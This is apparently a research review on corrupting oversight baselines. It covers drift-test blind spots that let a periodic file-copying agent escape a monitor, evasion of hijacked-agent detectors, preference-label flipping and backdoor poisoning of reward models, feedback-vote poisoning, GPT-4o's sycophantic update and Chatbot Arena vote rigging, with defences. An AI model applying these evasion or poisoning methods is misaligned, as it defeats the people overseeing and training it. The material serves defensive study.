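A defender might instead run a statistical test for drift and investigate whenever it raises an alarm. *Learn to Adapt* (Kuppa and Le-Khac, 2022) noted that most such tests assumed nobody was causing the drift on purpose. *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2025) showed which changes common tests cannot detect, even with unlimited data.

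Most of these tests compare a recent window of data with a reference window. They miss any change that leaves the overall mix the same in both. Suppose a monitor compares an agent's last seven days with the seven days before, and the agent copies customer files every Sunday. Every seven-day window contains one Sunday, so the windows always match.

Hinder and colleagues give exact conditions for three kinds of reference:

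| Reference window | Changes the test cannot detect |
|---|---|
| Slides along just behind the recent window | Patterns that repeat once per window length |
| Stays fixed | Patterns that repeat once per recent window and have the same average as the reference |
| Keeps growing | Any variation within the initial reference period, if the data then stays constant at that period's average |

These conditions are less alarming for a defender with a clean baseline. If the fixed reference contains no file copying, its average is zero, and any later window with some copying will differ from it. The attacker can only change the timing of behaviour that the baseline already contains. With limited data, though, a small enough change can still look like chance variation.

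Hinder and colleagues checked their theory in 500 runs on artificial streams of 1,000 points, and the results matched it with one exception. A repeating pattern escaped a test with a fixed reference of 100 points, but a reference of 150 points exposed it. Combining tests helps because a change has to escape all of them. If one test compares seven-day windows and another ten-day windows, a pattern must repeat both every seven days and every ten days to escape both, which leaves only patterns that repeat daily. Tests that look for any change within a single window avoid this weakness. Updating a test only once per batch worsens the weakness, since a change within the batch can go undetected.

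The same blind spots can be useful. Hinder and colleagues looked for leaks in a water network by comparing windows of pressure readings. With one-day windows, the detector flagged weekends, when people use water differently, but with one-week windows it did not flag this pattern and mainly found the leak.

### How published agent monitors have been tested

Very few published monitors for AI agents have been tested against an attacker who adapts to them. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) examined eleven evaluations of detectors that read the record of an agent's tool calls. Its search covered studies up to September 2026 but was not a systematic review. Only one of the eleven, an evaluation of a monitor called Praetor, included adaptive attackers. *ConfGuard*, which appeared later, also includes tests against an attacker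 who knows the monitor's thresholds.

The test data was unrealistic in other ways. Attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the samples. None of the evaluations varied that share, although Balachandran's estimates of self-poisoning and the limit on detection both depend heavily on it. Six evaluations did not test on data from a second source.

Abbasi and colleagues then ran their own tests on several detectors. One had an AUROC of 0.879 but would raise about 12 false alarms for every correct one if 2% of sessions were attacks. Detectors they trained on one collection of agent records did no better than chance on another, with AUROCs between 0.47 and 0.52.

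Some detectors also relied on details that an attacker controls. Many attacks on agents hide instructions in a tool's output, such as a web page that the agent reads. When Abbasi and colleagues lengthened these outputs, one detector's detection rate fell from 77.1% to 3.3% and another's fell from 68.2% to zero. They didn't check whether the longer attacks would still have fooled the agent. Lengthening the outputs is a form of evasion, and their comparison of the eleven evaluations doesn't cover baseline poisoning.

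One detector flagged between 50% and 72% of attack-free traces when it was used on agents with unfamiliar tools. Resetting its threshold on 200 unlabelled traces reduced this to between 22% and 31%. But after the same kind of reset, another detector caught only 12% to 27% of attacks when 2% of sessions contained them.

A monitor called AlignmentCheck did better on unfamiliar data. It uses a language model to judge whether each of the agent's actions serves the user's request, so it has no record of past traffic for an attacker to poison. Abbasi and colleagues ran it with an openly available model and measured an AUROC of 0.930 on the collection where the trained detectors had failed. But if 2% of sessions were attacks, about nine in ten of its alarms would be false.

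## Paid annotators who flip preference labels

A monitor like AlignmentCheck is usually tested by comparing its judgements with those of paid human raters. Labels from these raters also train the reward models that steer a model's behaviour. A rater who deliberately marks the worse answer as better can therefore corrupt both the model and the test of its monitor.

### From labels to scores

A reward model gives each answer a score, *r*. To learn the scores from labels, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952. It makes the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B depend only on the difference between their scores:

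$$P(A\text{ beats }B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}.$$

If A and B have equal scores, the formula gives each a 50% chance of being preferred. The gap between their scores can also be calculated from votes, as the natural logarithm of the ratio of votes for A to votes for B. If 80 of 100 raters prefer A, the gap is ln(80/20), or 1.39. The table shows what happens when an attacker flips some of those 80 labels.

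| Labels flipped | Recorded votes for A | Gap between A and B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 1.39 |
| 10 | 70 | 0.85 |
| 20 | 60 | 0.41 |
| 30 | 50 | 0 |
| 40 | 40 | −0.41 |

Thirty flips erase the preference and further flips reverse it, but an attacker may need fewer. Suppose a monitor flags any reply that scores at least one point below a reference answer. If A is the reference, the monitor flags B when no labels are flipped but passes it after ten flips.

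Flips change the gap most when raters nearly agree. If 99 of 100 raters prefer A, the gap is 4.60, and ten flips reduce it to 2.09.

Preference datasets often contain only one label per pair, so a reward model has to learn from patterns across many pairs. Flipped labels on one topic can therefore change the scores the model gives to answers that nobody rated.

### Judges tested on the same labels

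Suppose a developer tests two automated judges on 100 labelled pairs. The sound judge agrees with honest raters on 90 of them. The other judge was trained on poisoned labels and gives the opposite verdict on 30 of those 90, so it agrees on only 60. If the attacker has also flipped the labels of those 30 pairs in the test set, the sound judge scores 60 and the corrupted one scores 90, so the developer keeps the corrupted one.

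A clean test set prevents this only if it covers the behaviour the attacker changed. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) trained two models on HH-RLHF, a public collection of preference pairs from Anthropic, after poisoning 10% of the pairs. The poisoned pairs taught the models to speak negatively about AI when a prompt touched on the subject. Both models did so more often on new prompts, yet their scores on a clean benchmark still improved with training.

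### Attackers who can only flip labels

An ordinary annotator sees two finished answers and picks one. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *RLHFPoison*, studied what an attacker could do by making only that choice. Their attack, RankPoison, aimed to make a model write longer answers, which cost more when customers pay by length. They used the language model LLaMA-7B and flipped 5% of the labels in PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset that records which of two answers is less harmful. They chose pairs in which raters had preferred a much shorter answer and a clean reward model gave both answers similar safety scores.

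The average answer grew from 63 to 86 tokens (words or parts of words). When Wang and colleagues instead picked pairs at random from all those with a shorter preferred answer, the average grew only to 74. The random flips also did more visible damage, raising the share of harmful answers from 7.4% to 13.7%, compared with 9.9% for RankPoison. Under RankPoison, the reward model's accuracy at telling safer answers from more harmful ones fell only from 69.9% to 69.0%, so a developer who watched only that figure would probably have missed the attack.

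Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, targeted what reward models learn about safety. They trained reward models on about 102,000 preference pairs and used a sparse autoencoder, which separates a model's internal activity into features people can interpret, to find features related to safety. They then flipped the labels on the pairs that taught safety most strongly. The table gives results for a reward model built on Llama-3.2-3B, scored out of 100 on a public benchmark.

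| Labels flipped | Safety, chosen flips | Chat, chosen flips | Safety, random flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.9 | 89.1 | 94.9 |
| 0.5% | 86.9 | 90.8 | 94.7 |
| 1% | 84.2 | 91.1 | 94.5 |
| 2.5% | 82.2 | 90.8 | 93.9 |
| 5% | 75.1 | 90.5 | 93.9 |

Shi and colleagues found that about 500 well-chosen flips harmed safety far more than 5,000 random ones, without lowering the model's score for ordinary conversation. However, they could choose from the whole dataset. A contractor who labels a random 5% of the pairs would see only about 25 of the best 500 targets. The results therefore apply better to someone with access to the full dataset, such as an employee of the labelling company, than to a single rater.

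### Finding the fewest flips

RankPoison chooses its flips by rules of thumb, so it may use more of them than it needs. In *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025) worked out how to reach a chosen reward function with as few flips as possible. Suppose a reward model scores answers only by length. Flipping one pair whose answers differ by 100 words has the same effect as flipping ten pairs whose answers differ by 10 words each. A real reward model uses thousands of features, but as long as those features stay fixed during training, any two sets of flips that add up to the same total on every feature produce the same reward function. An attacker can therefore search for the smaller set.

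Kusaka and colleagues applied this to RankPoison attacks that flipped 5% of labels. They trained Phi-3.5-mini and two sizes of Llama 2 with direct preference optimization (DPO), which adjusts a language model on preference labels without a separate reward model. On the 160,800 pairs of HH-RLHF, the search removed 20% to 30% of the flips, so the attacks needed to flip about 3.5% to 4% of the labels. On 73,907 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, it removed 8% to 13% of the flips.

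The saving reduced the effect on HH-RLHF, where answers from Phi-3.5-mini became 27% longer on average instead of 55%. DPO changes the features during training, so the theory no longer guarantees the same result.

On a third dataset, with only 3,820 pairs, the search did not reduce the number of labels the attacker had to flip, because the models had more features than there were training pairs. A larger dataset gives the attacker more interchangeable pairs, so the number of flips an attack needs grows more slowly than the dataset.

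*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) studies the same problem for a fixed dataset and a simplified model that scores answers by a weighted sum of features. It shows that each flip pushes training in a fixed direction by a fixed amount, whatever the model has learned so far. The attacker then has to find a few flips whose pushes add up to the desired one.

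Yang and colleagues tested their search methods on pairs from the Stanford Human Preferences dataset by planting an attack and checking whether the methods could find it. In a set of 50 pairs, both methods recovered all seven planted flips (14% of the pairs). Training on these flips left the model's behaviour about 19 times further from the clean model's than from the attacker's target. A second test hid ten flips among 401 pairs (2.5%). Because they built each test so that a successful attack existed, these percentages do not show how many flips a typical target needs.

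The same analysis can rule some attacks out. If the strongest single flip gives a push of size *B*, and no two flips push in directions more similar than μ (from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical), then *K* flips can give a combined push of at most

$$B\sqrt{K+\mu K(K-1)}.$$

If the flips push in unrelated directions, 100 of them have at most 10 times the effect of one, compared with 100 times if their pushes are identical. A dataset of varied comparisons is therefore harder to steer than one full of near-duplicates. A defender can use the bound to certify that no attack with a given number of flips can reach a particular target, but must specify that target in advance.

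### Attackers who also write the answers

Someone who supplies the prompts or answers can do more than a rater, such as planting a backdoor by adding a trigger phrase to some prompts. *PoisonBench* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) compared 22 models under such attacks. One test altered 3% of the pairs in HH-RLHF by adding a trigger to the prompt and rewriting the preferred answer to mention a chosen name, such as a brand or a politician.

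Mentions of the name when the trigger was present rose by less than one percentage point on average in the most resistant model, Yi-1.5-9b, and by 82 points in the most vulnerable, Qwen-1.5-14b. Mentions without the trigger changed by less than two points in 19 of the 22 models. Larger models were not reliably more resistant. In the Qwen-2.5 family, the average rise was 8 points for the smallest model, 78 for the 14-billion-parameter model and 54 for the 32-billion-parameter model. Fu and colleagues also found that the effect grew roughly with the logarithm of the poisoned share, so the first few poisoned pairs have the most effect.

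An attacker can also spread the poison over several stages of training. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) poisoned the example conversations that teach a model to refuse harmful requests, the preference pairs used to train it afterwards, or both. They added a trigger and a harmful answer to the conversations, and added the trigger to the preference pairs and swapped their labels. The table shows how often Qwen3 1.7B, trained with DPO, then complied with harmful requests that contained the trigger.

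| Refusal examples poisoned | Preference pairs poisoned | Compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 4% | None | 0% |
| None | 1.5% | 92.8% |
| 0.5% | 1% | 100% |
| 2% | 0.5% | 60.8% |

Clean preference training seemed to remove the behaviour planted in the first stage, but a small amount of poisoned data in the second stage brought it back. The percentages refer to datasets of different sizes, so the rows don't compare equal numbers of changed examples.

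The contrast was sharper when Sanderson and colleagues trained a separate reward model. Neither poisoned dataset had much effect alone, even with 5% of the preference pairs flipped, but the attack succeeded in the larger models when both were used. A developer who tested the datasets separately would therefore have approved both.

In a third kind of attack, the attacker supplies the answers and leaves the labelling to honest raters. Duan, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Illusion*, tried this on models that generate pictures. They altered harmless-looking pictures so that the image encoder, which turns a picture into numbers for the reward model, detected the attacker's chosen concept in them. They paired each altered picture with a worse one, so raters had good reason to prefer the altered picture. Success rates reached 96.88% across the study's versions of the attack, including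 some in which the attacker also set the labels. The version with honest labels requires detailed knowledge of the encoder, which is realistic when developers use an openly available one.

### Careless and undecided raters

In all these experiments, researchers changed the data themselves. Duan and colleagues say their study assumes that an attacker has access to the rating workforce, an assumption they could not verify. Real datasets also contain bad labels that nobody planted.

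Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, point to sixty years of behavioural research in which people answered questions without having an opinion, or formed one on the spot based on how the question was worded. They argue that this is common for the value judgements that matter most in alignment. For example, a rater paid per comparison may have no view on which of two replies about assisted dying is better, but must still choose one.

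Random clicking weakens a measured preference, but coordinated labels can reverse it. In the earlier example, where 80 of 100 raters prefer A, the expected gap falls from 1.39 to about 1.21 if ten of the 100 click at random, and to 0.94 if the same ten always choose B. More random clicking would bring the gap closer to zero but never change its sign. Carelessness can also bias a baseline, however, because careless errors aren't always random. In the two datasets that Ghafouri and colleagues examined, inconsistent raters leaned in a particular direction.

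### Duplicate ratings and known answers

The obvious defence against bad labels is to have several people label each pair and take the majority. If each rater errs independently 10% of the time, the majority of three is wrong only 2.8% of the time. Similarly, if 10% of raters are colluding and the platform assigns raters at random, colluders hold a majority on only 2.8% of three-person panels. But if raters can pick their own tasks, colluders can form a majority on every pair they want to target.

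On contested questions, one colluder per pair may be enough to flip the majority label. Suppose each honest rater has a 60% chance of preferring A. Three honest raters then produce a majority for A 65% of the time. If a colluder who always chooses B replaces one of them, A wins only if both remaining raters choose it, which happens 36% of the time.

Majority voting also discards information about how divided the raters were, so some developers keep every label instead, which gives less protection. In tests on artificial data, Kusaka and colleagues found that collecting more labels per pair barely changed the share of labels an attacker had to flip. The extra labels also let the attacker hit the target more precisely, because they could shift each pair's votes in smaller steps.

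Labelling companies can also mix in comparisons whose correct label they already know. This works well against annotators who don't read the answers they compare, since someone guessing at random on 20 such items has only a 0.6% chance of getting 16 or more right. But an attacker who labels honestly except on one topic will pass unless the test items cover that topic. Good test items have an obvious correct label, but the attacker will often prefer pairs where a wrong label looks like a matter of taste. According to Duan and colleagues, their altered pictures pass known-answer checks and rater trust scores by construction, since the raters are honest.

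### When agreement misleads

Platforms can also compare raters with one another and drop those who disagree most. Suppose ten raters label many pairs on one topic. Six are honest, and each independently prefers the safer answer 70% of the time. The other four have agreed to always choose the riskier one. Each colluder matches the other three colluders every time and each honest rater 30% of the time, for an average agreement of 53%. Two honest raters agree only 58% of the time, and each honest rater's average agreement with the other nine raters is 46%. A platform using this check would therefore drop honest raters first.

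Now suppose that only two of the ten consistently choose the other answer, and do so honestly, perhaps because they belong to a community that reads a common phrase as an insult. Their average agreement is 38%, compared with 52% for the rest, so the platform drops them. The expected gap between the two answers rises from 0.24 to 0.85, and the reward model learns that the question is much less contested than it is. The platform cannot tell from the labels alone whether a small group of dissenters is lying or sincerely disagrees. It needs other evidence, such as the raters' written reasons, or payment and login records that link their accounts.

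Checking whether raters agree with themselves avoids penalizing a minority for its views, but removing those who don't can change the baseline substantially. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed highly inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on whether content was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts, and average ratings moved by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. The new verdicts are better if those raters really had no opinion, but either way, whoever sets the cut-off has great influence over the baseline. A disciplined attacker can also easily answer consistently, and is more likely to pass this filter than an honest person who finds the question hard.

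### Filtering suspicious labels

A developer can also look for labels that seem wrong instead of judging raters. Shi and colleagues also used their safety features to discard the pairs whose preferred answer looked least safe compared with the rejected one. Removing 4% of the pairs this way raised the 3B reward model's safety score from 94.9 to 96.5, while removing a random 4% resulted in a score of 94.3.

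They ran this filter on the original data, not on the data they had poisoned. It should work well against their attack, because swapping the labels of a pair reverses the sign of its safety score. The pairs that taught safety most strongly would fall to the bottom of the ranking, where the filter removes them first. But the scores come from a reward model trained on the same kind of labels. If that model was trained on the flipped pairs, its safety scores may be distorted too, so the developer needs a scoring model trained on labels they trust.

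*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) proposes a defence that removes the *K* preference pairs that could affect training most if their labels were flipped, where *K* is the largest number of flips the defender expects. This potential effect depends on how different the two answers in a pair are, not on which one the annotator preferred. An attacker who can only flip labels therefore cannot influence which pairs the defence removes, but one who also writes the answers can.

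Yang and colleagues tested the defence on 160,000 pairs with 30% of the labels flipped, which they describe as a severe stress test. They measured how far the trained model's choices were from those of a model trained on clean labels, with 0 meaning no difference. When the attacker flipped the pairs with the greatest potential effect, the defence cut the distance from 0.155 to 0.018. This is close to a best case, since the defence removes the pairs that the attacker chose.

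A targeted attack that spread its flips more widely was much harder to stop. A penalty that keeps the model near its starting point held the distance to 0.130, and also removing pairs lowered it only to 0.118. The defence discards 48,000 pairs in this test, whether or not anyone flipped their labels. In further tests with fewer flips, that loss and the bias from the penalty could outweigh the attack's harm, so the defence may do more harm than good against attacks on the scale of RankPoison. Its mathematical guarantee also fails entirely if the attacker flips more labels than the defender assumed.

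### Removing the gain from misreporting

Some raters may flip labels to make the model share their views rather than to sabotage it, and exaggerating their preferences can help. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes how training on pooled preference labels can behave like a Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how many others it beats on each ballot. Suppose three raters rank three answers A, B, C and two rank them B, A, C. A wins by eight points to seven. If the two raters who favour B falsely rank A below C, A drops to six points and B wins.

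An aggregation rule is strategyproof if no rater can gain by misreporting their preferences. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, showed that existing methods for combining raters with different preferences are not strategyproof. Under one of these methods, a single strategic rater can, in the worst case, make the result almost arbitrarily bad by claiming a strong preference about a feature that nobody cares about.

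Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that with *k* raters, any strategyproof method, meaning one where no rater can gain by misreporting preferences, can do as badly as 1/*k* of the best achievable average satisfaction. The proof uses a classic voting theorem, under which a strategyproof rule must either always follow the same voter or always choose between the same two options. With ten raters, following only one could leave the other nine with nothing they want.

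They therefore propose a compromise based on the median. Suppose five raters want a model's caution set at 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6. The mean is 4, but the last rater can raise it to 6 by asking for 16. The median is also 4, and it stays at 4 however high a number that rater asks for. Their method estimates each rater's preferences separately, takes the median for each feature, and allows for uncertainty in the estimates. Under some conditions, the most a rater can gain by lying shrinks as the number of labels grows. One condition is that the model can adjust each feature independently, which is doubtful when more caution also means less helpfulness.

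The definition covers one rater who lies while the others' labels stay fixed, so it gives no protection against raters who collude. Three of the five raters could together set the median wherever they liked. One person could do the same with three accounts, or with AI agents posing as raters.

The danger from lone raters may also be smaller than the worst case suggests. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) shows that the extra influence raters can gain by manipulating how often they choose each answer shrinks exponentially as they become more decisive. A rater who already picks A 99% of the time has almost no room to exaggerate, but contested value questions produce many raters who are torn between two answers and have plenty of room to do so.

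Payment can also reward honesty. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points to older schemes for eliciting honest opinions when nobody can check the right answer, such as Bayesian truth serum, which favours answers that prove more common than people predicted. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) seeks a method that gives honest workers more pay or more influence over time than they could get by misreporting. Such schemes suit workers who care about their earnings from the platform, but they do little against someone whom an outsider pays more to lie. Schemes that pay raters for matching one another also reward colluders who agree on their answers in advance.

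## User votes as a measure of human preference

AI companies also learn from people they neither pay nor choose. ChatGPT users can give an answer a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and public websites let visitors vote on which of two models answered better. A company may train its model to give answers like those users upvoted, and may also treat a high share of upvotes as evidence that a new version behaves well. In both cases the votes serve as a baseline that anyone can add to.

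### The feedback button

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, July 2025) tested whether one ordinary user's votes could change what a model later tells everyone. A later version appeared at a 2026 workshop of ICLR, a machine-learning conference. The attacker can write prompts and vote on the answers but, unlike the attackers in PoisonBench, cannot write the answers.

A model's answers vary from one attempt to the next, so an attacker can look for prompts that sometimes produce the answer they want, then upvote that answer when it appears and downvote the alternative. If the company later trains on these votes, the wanted answer becomes more likely, and some of the change carries over to other people's questions on the same subject.

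The attacker can't reward an answer that never appears, and gains little by rewarding one that always does. Suppose the model has only two possible answers and gives the wanted one with probability *p*. In a simple model of training, an upvote for the wanted answer shifts the odds by an amount proportional to 1 − *p*, and a downvote for the other answer shifts them by an amount proportional to *p*. The average shift per attempt is then proportional to

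$$p(1-p)+(1-p)p=2p(1-p).$$

This is largest when *p* is 50% and about a fifth as large at 5% or 95%. Hillel and colleagues therefore aimed for prompts that made both answers about equally likely. The answer they wanted appeared in 43% of attempts with GPT-5, about 47% with Qwen 2.5-7B and 68% with Zephyr-7B-beta. They used GPT-5 only for this check and ran their main training experiments on Zephyr.

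### What 200 votes changed

The standard experiment used 2,000 rated answers, 200 from the attacker and the rest from a public collection of ordinary feedback. Hillel and colleagues trained the model with KTO, a method that learns from upvotes and downvotes on single answers instead of comparisons between pairs of answers.

One attack promoted a false description of an invented animal. The model chose that description in 5% of two-option questions before training and in 51% afterwards, or 65% if the attacker's prompts also contained the question that other users would ask. An attack with false financial news raised the share of false choices from 34% to about 81%. The model's score on a short general-knowledge test barely changed.

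Two-option questions make the attack look stronger than it is. A result of 51% is close to the 50% expected from guessing, which suggests that the model had become unsure rather than adopted the false claim. When Hillel and colleagues asked open questions about the animal or the news, the model returned to its original answers in every test with up to 5,000 examples, even when 40% of them were poisoned. With 5,000 poisoned examples out of 10,000, it gave false answers 16% of the time.

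Insecure code was easier to plant. With the standard 200 poisoned examples, 60% of the model's answers to open coding tasks switched off a security check. Hillel and colleagues suggest that making a model prefer something it already knows how to do is easier than teaching it a new fact. The training method also mattered, as repeating the animal attack with DPO produced an effect of only 11% on two-option questions and 5% on open ones.

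The number of poisoned votes mattered more than their share. In the news attack, 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 clean ones still led to false choices 73% of the time. In the running averages that Kloft and Laskov studied, every normal point pulls the centre back, but an honest vote on a pasta recipe doesn't correct a false claim about the stock market. Other users' votes therefore protect a model mainly on subjects that many of them vote on, which leaves obscure subjects most exposed. Nobody has shown that 100 votes would still matter among the millions that a large company might collect.

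The attack also assumes that the company trains on votes fairly directly and doesn't filter out the attacker's votes. Hillel and colleagues tested no defences, but their results suggest two. A company could limit how many votes from one account enter the training data. It could also discard votes on answers that mostly repeat text from the prompt, since an attacker who wants to plant a new claim usually has to put it in the prompt. This filter would miss votes that reinforce bad habits the model already shows unprompted.

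### The GPT-4o update that flattered users

User votes can mislead a developer even when nobody is attacking. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday, 25 April, changed the model's instructions on Sunday in response to this behavior, and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

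OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes votes as one of several causes of the sycophancy. The update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. In its early assessment, OpenAI thought that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. It thought the votes had probably amplified the problem, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. In a shorter statement a few days earlier, OpenAI had said that it focused too much on short-term feedback.

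Users' reactions also helped the update pass its review. Before the launch, OpenAI gave the new version to a small group of users, who seemed to like it, judging by measures such as their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and their choices between answers. OpenAI had therefore trained the model partly to win approval and then tested it partly on whether it did. A similar overlap kept testing from exposing the flaw in the judge that was trained and tested on flipped labels.

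Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but the company had no launch test for flattery and released the model because the user data was positive. Filtering out suspicious accounts wouldn't have helped, since the votes were sincere, and neither would using a median or majority vote if most users leaned the same way. OpenAI responded by adding tests for flattery and allowing concerns about a model's behaviour to block a launch even when user data looks good.

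### How votes become a ranking

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is a website that ranks AI models by public vote. A visitor enters a prompt, and two randomly chosen models answer it anonymously. After the visitor picks the better answer, the site reveals the models' names. According to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes cast before the names appear count towards the ranking, and visitors may vote as often as they like.

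Arena fits Bradley-Terry scores to all the votes together. On the usual scale, a model with a 100-point lead should win 64% of its votes against the lower-scoring model, and one with a 10-point lead only 51.4%. Models a few points apart are almost tied, so a small number of votes can reverse their order.

For example, suppose a model has won half of its 20,000 votes against equally strong opponents. Ignoring any effect on the opponents' scores, an attacker needs about 290 extra wins to raise the model's score by five points. They would need about 1,170 if the model had 80,000 earlier votes, but only about 15 if it had 1,000. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* sets 1,000 votes as the minimum for listing a new model, although most have more. The site may also show new models more often, which gives an attacker more chances to vote on them.

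### Recognizing an anonymous model

To promote one model, an attacker first has to recognize its answers. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (Huang et al., 2025) showed that this is fairly easy. Models often state their name or their maker's name when asked, but Arena discards votes on such answers. Word choice can also identify a model. Huang and colleagues collected answers from 22 models and trained simple classifiers to recognize one model's answers by word frequency. With the most revealing kinds of prompt, the classifiers were right more than 95% of the time for most of the models. Answer length alone identified the model 63% to 78% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

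The researchers then simulated an attack on a copy of the ranking built from about 1.7 million real votes. The simulated attacker recognized the target model 95% of the time and voted only when that model seemed to be one of the two being compared.

| Target model | Change in rank | Votes | Prompts submitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (experimental) | 2 to 1 | 696 | 45,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5 to 4 | 322 | 18,000 |
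| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5 to 1 | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| Llama-13B | 129 to 128 | 126 | 10,000 |
| Llama-13B | 129 to 125 | 381 | 24,000 |

With about 130 models in the ranking, each appears in only about one comparison in 65, so the attacker has to submit far more prompts than votes. Llama-13B was easier to move in the ranking than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, partly because it had only 2,443 earlier votes, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet had 47,703.

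### Voting on other models

Most of those prompts don't produce a vote on the target model, but *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) shows that votes on other models can also help it. Because Arena calculates all the scores together, any vote can affect any model's rank. If the model just above the target loses to a third model, for example, its score falls and the target may overtake it.

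Min and colleagues simulated 20,000 rigged votes by an attacker who always knew which models were answering. Target models rose by about ten places on average, compared with four when the attacker concentrated on comparisons that included the target. They rose by five or six places even when they never appeared in the comparisons. Casting 100,000 honest votes during the attack reduced the rise by only about one place.

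The paper also reports that hundreds of rigged votes can be enough to improve a model's rank. Min and colleagues count every comparison the attacker takes part in as a vote, so this figure corresponds to the last column of the table above, where the smallest number is 10,000.

In a more realistic test with 25 models and about 23,000 earlier votes, the attacker had to use a classifier that was right about 79% of the time to identify the models. The target models still rose an average of five places when the attacker had the full record of past votes, and three when the attacker had only the public scores.

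Removing votes can be just as effective. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) shows that a few votes can decide which models rank highest, and gives a method for finding those votes. A site could use the method to choose which votes to inspect first. A filter that wrongly discards a few honest votes could also change the leader.

### Making votes harder to rig

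Huang and colleagues estimated that the attack would cost about $440 on a site with no defences, nearly all of it for training the classifier. Arena already had bot detection and limits on how fast people could vote. After the researchers reported the problem in August 2024, Arena worked with them on further measures, including logins and CAPTCHAs (puzzles meant to stop bots). When the researchers published their work in January 2025, Arena knew of no attempt to rig the ranking.

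One of their proposals was to ignore or discount votes on prompts that someone has used before. They estimated that an attacker would then spend about $2.20 on each new prompt, or roughly $99,000 for the 45,000 prompts in the first row of the table. This assumes that each prompt needs its own classifier. Min and colleagues' classifier also worked on prompts it hadn't seen in training, so an attacker could probably avoid most of that cost. It correctly identified between 22 and 30 of the 30 answers from each of three models on the real site.

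A site can also compare each visitor's votes with a baseline of how ordinary visitors vote. An attacker can defeat this check by following the public ranking whenever the target isn't involved. Huang and colleagues suggest publishing slightly altered scores, so that an attacker who copies the public ranking also copies its errors and stands out. Larger errors make the attacker easier to detect but the published ranking less accurate. Min and colleagues found that, when the scores were unaltered, an attacker who made about 20% of their votes look normal reduced the detection rate to 20% and lost less than 15% of the target's improvement in rank.

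They also tried discarding surprising votes. Even when the filter removed every vote against a model with more than a 70% chance of winning, rigging still raised the target model by six or seven places. Such a filter also throws out genuine upsets, which makes strong models look further ahead than they are.

According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the site has removed votes from users with statistically anomalous voting patterns since September 2025. In January 2026, it began applying its filter for revealed identities more consistently and removing duplicate votes from its text-to-image and video rankings. The January changes moved the rankings only slightly. Arena now shows the range of ranks that each model could plausibly hold, so readers can see when two models are nearly tied. That range accounts for chance variation in the votes but not for rigging.

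Outsiders now have a financial motive to rig the ranking. *Will prediction markets turn your platform into a bot target*, by the security vendor Castle, describes a bet on the website Polymarket about which company will have the best AI model at the end of 2026. Arena's text ranking at noon Eastern Time on 31 December decides the winner, so an attacker would only have to keep false votes in the ranking until then. Castle points out that the 2025 simulations don't show what rigging would cost against Arena's current defences.

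### Gaming a ranking with honest votes

A company can also improve its rank without casting any votes, by privately testing many variants and releasing the one with the highest score. *The Leaderboard Illusion* found that one provider had privately tested 27 variants before releasing a model that took second place. The highest of many scores tends to be inflated by luck. If 27 equally good variants have scores with a standard error of five points, the highest score will be about ten points too high on average. Arena now labels a privately tested model's score as preliminary until enough people have voted on the public version, which should correct most of this error.

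A company can also train a model to please voters. Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident* reports that Meta submitted a specially tuned version of Llama 4, which ranked second. Meta had labelled it experimental, but many users assumed it was the same as the public release, which lacked its expressive, emoji-filled style. As with GPT-4o, the votes were honest, and the model had learned to appeal to voters.

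### Thumbs and leaderboard votes compared

An attacker can start with an ordinary user account whether the target is Arena or a company's feedback button, but the feedback button probably takes less work. An attacker using the button knows which model is answering and can choose prompts that produce the wanted answer about half the time, so they could upvote that answer 200 times in roughly 400 attempts. Huang and colleagues' attacker needed 45,000 prompts to move one model from second place to first on Arena. However, the company may never train on the feedback votes, so the attacker can't be sure they will have any effect.

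Arena publishes its ranking code and part of its data, so outsiders can fairly easily estimate how far a given set of votes would move a model in the rankings. Researchers found the weaknesses described above by running simulations on those public votes. Attackers can also use the public scores to plan and disguise their votes.

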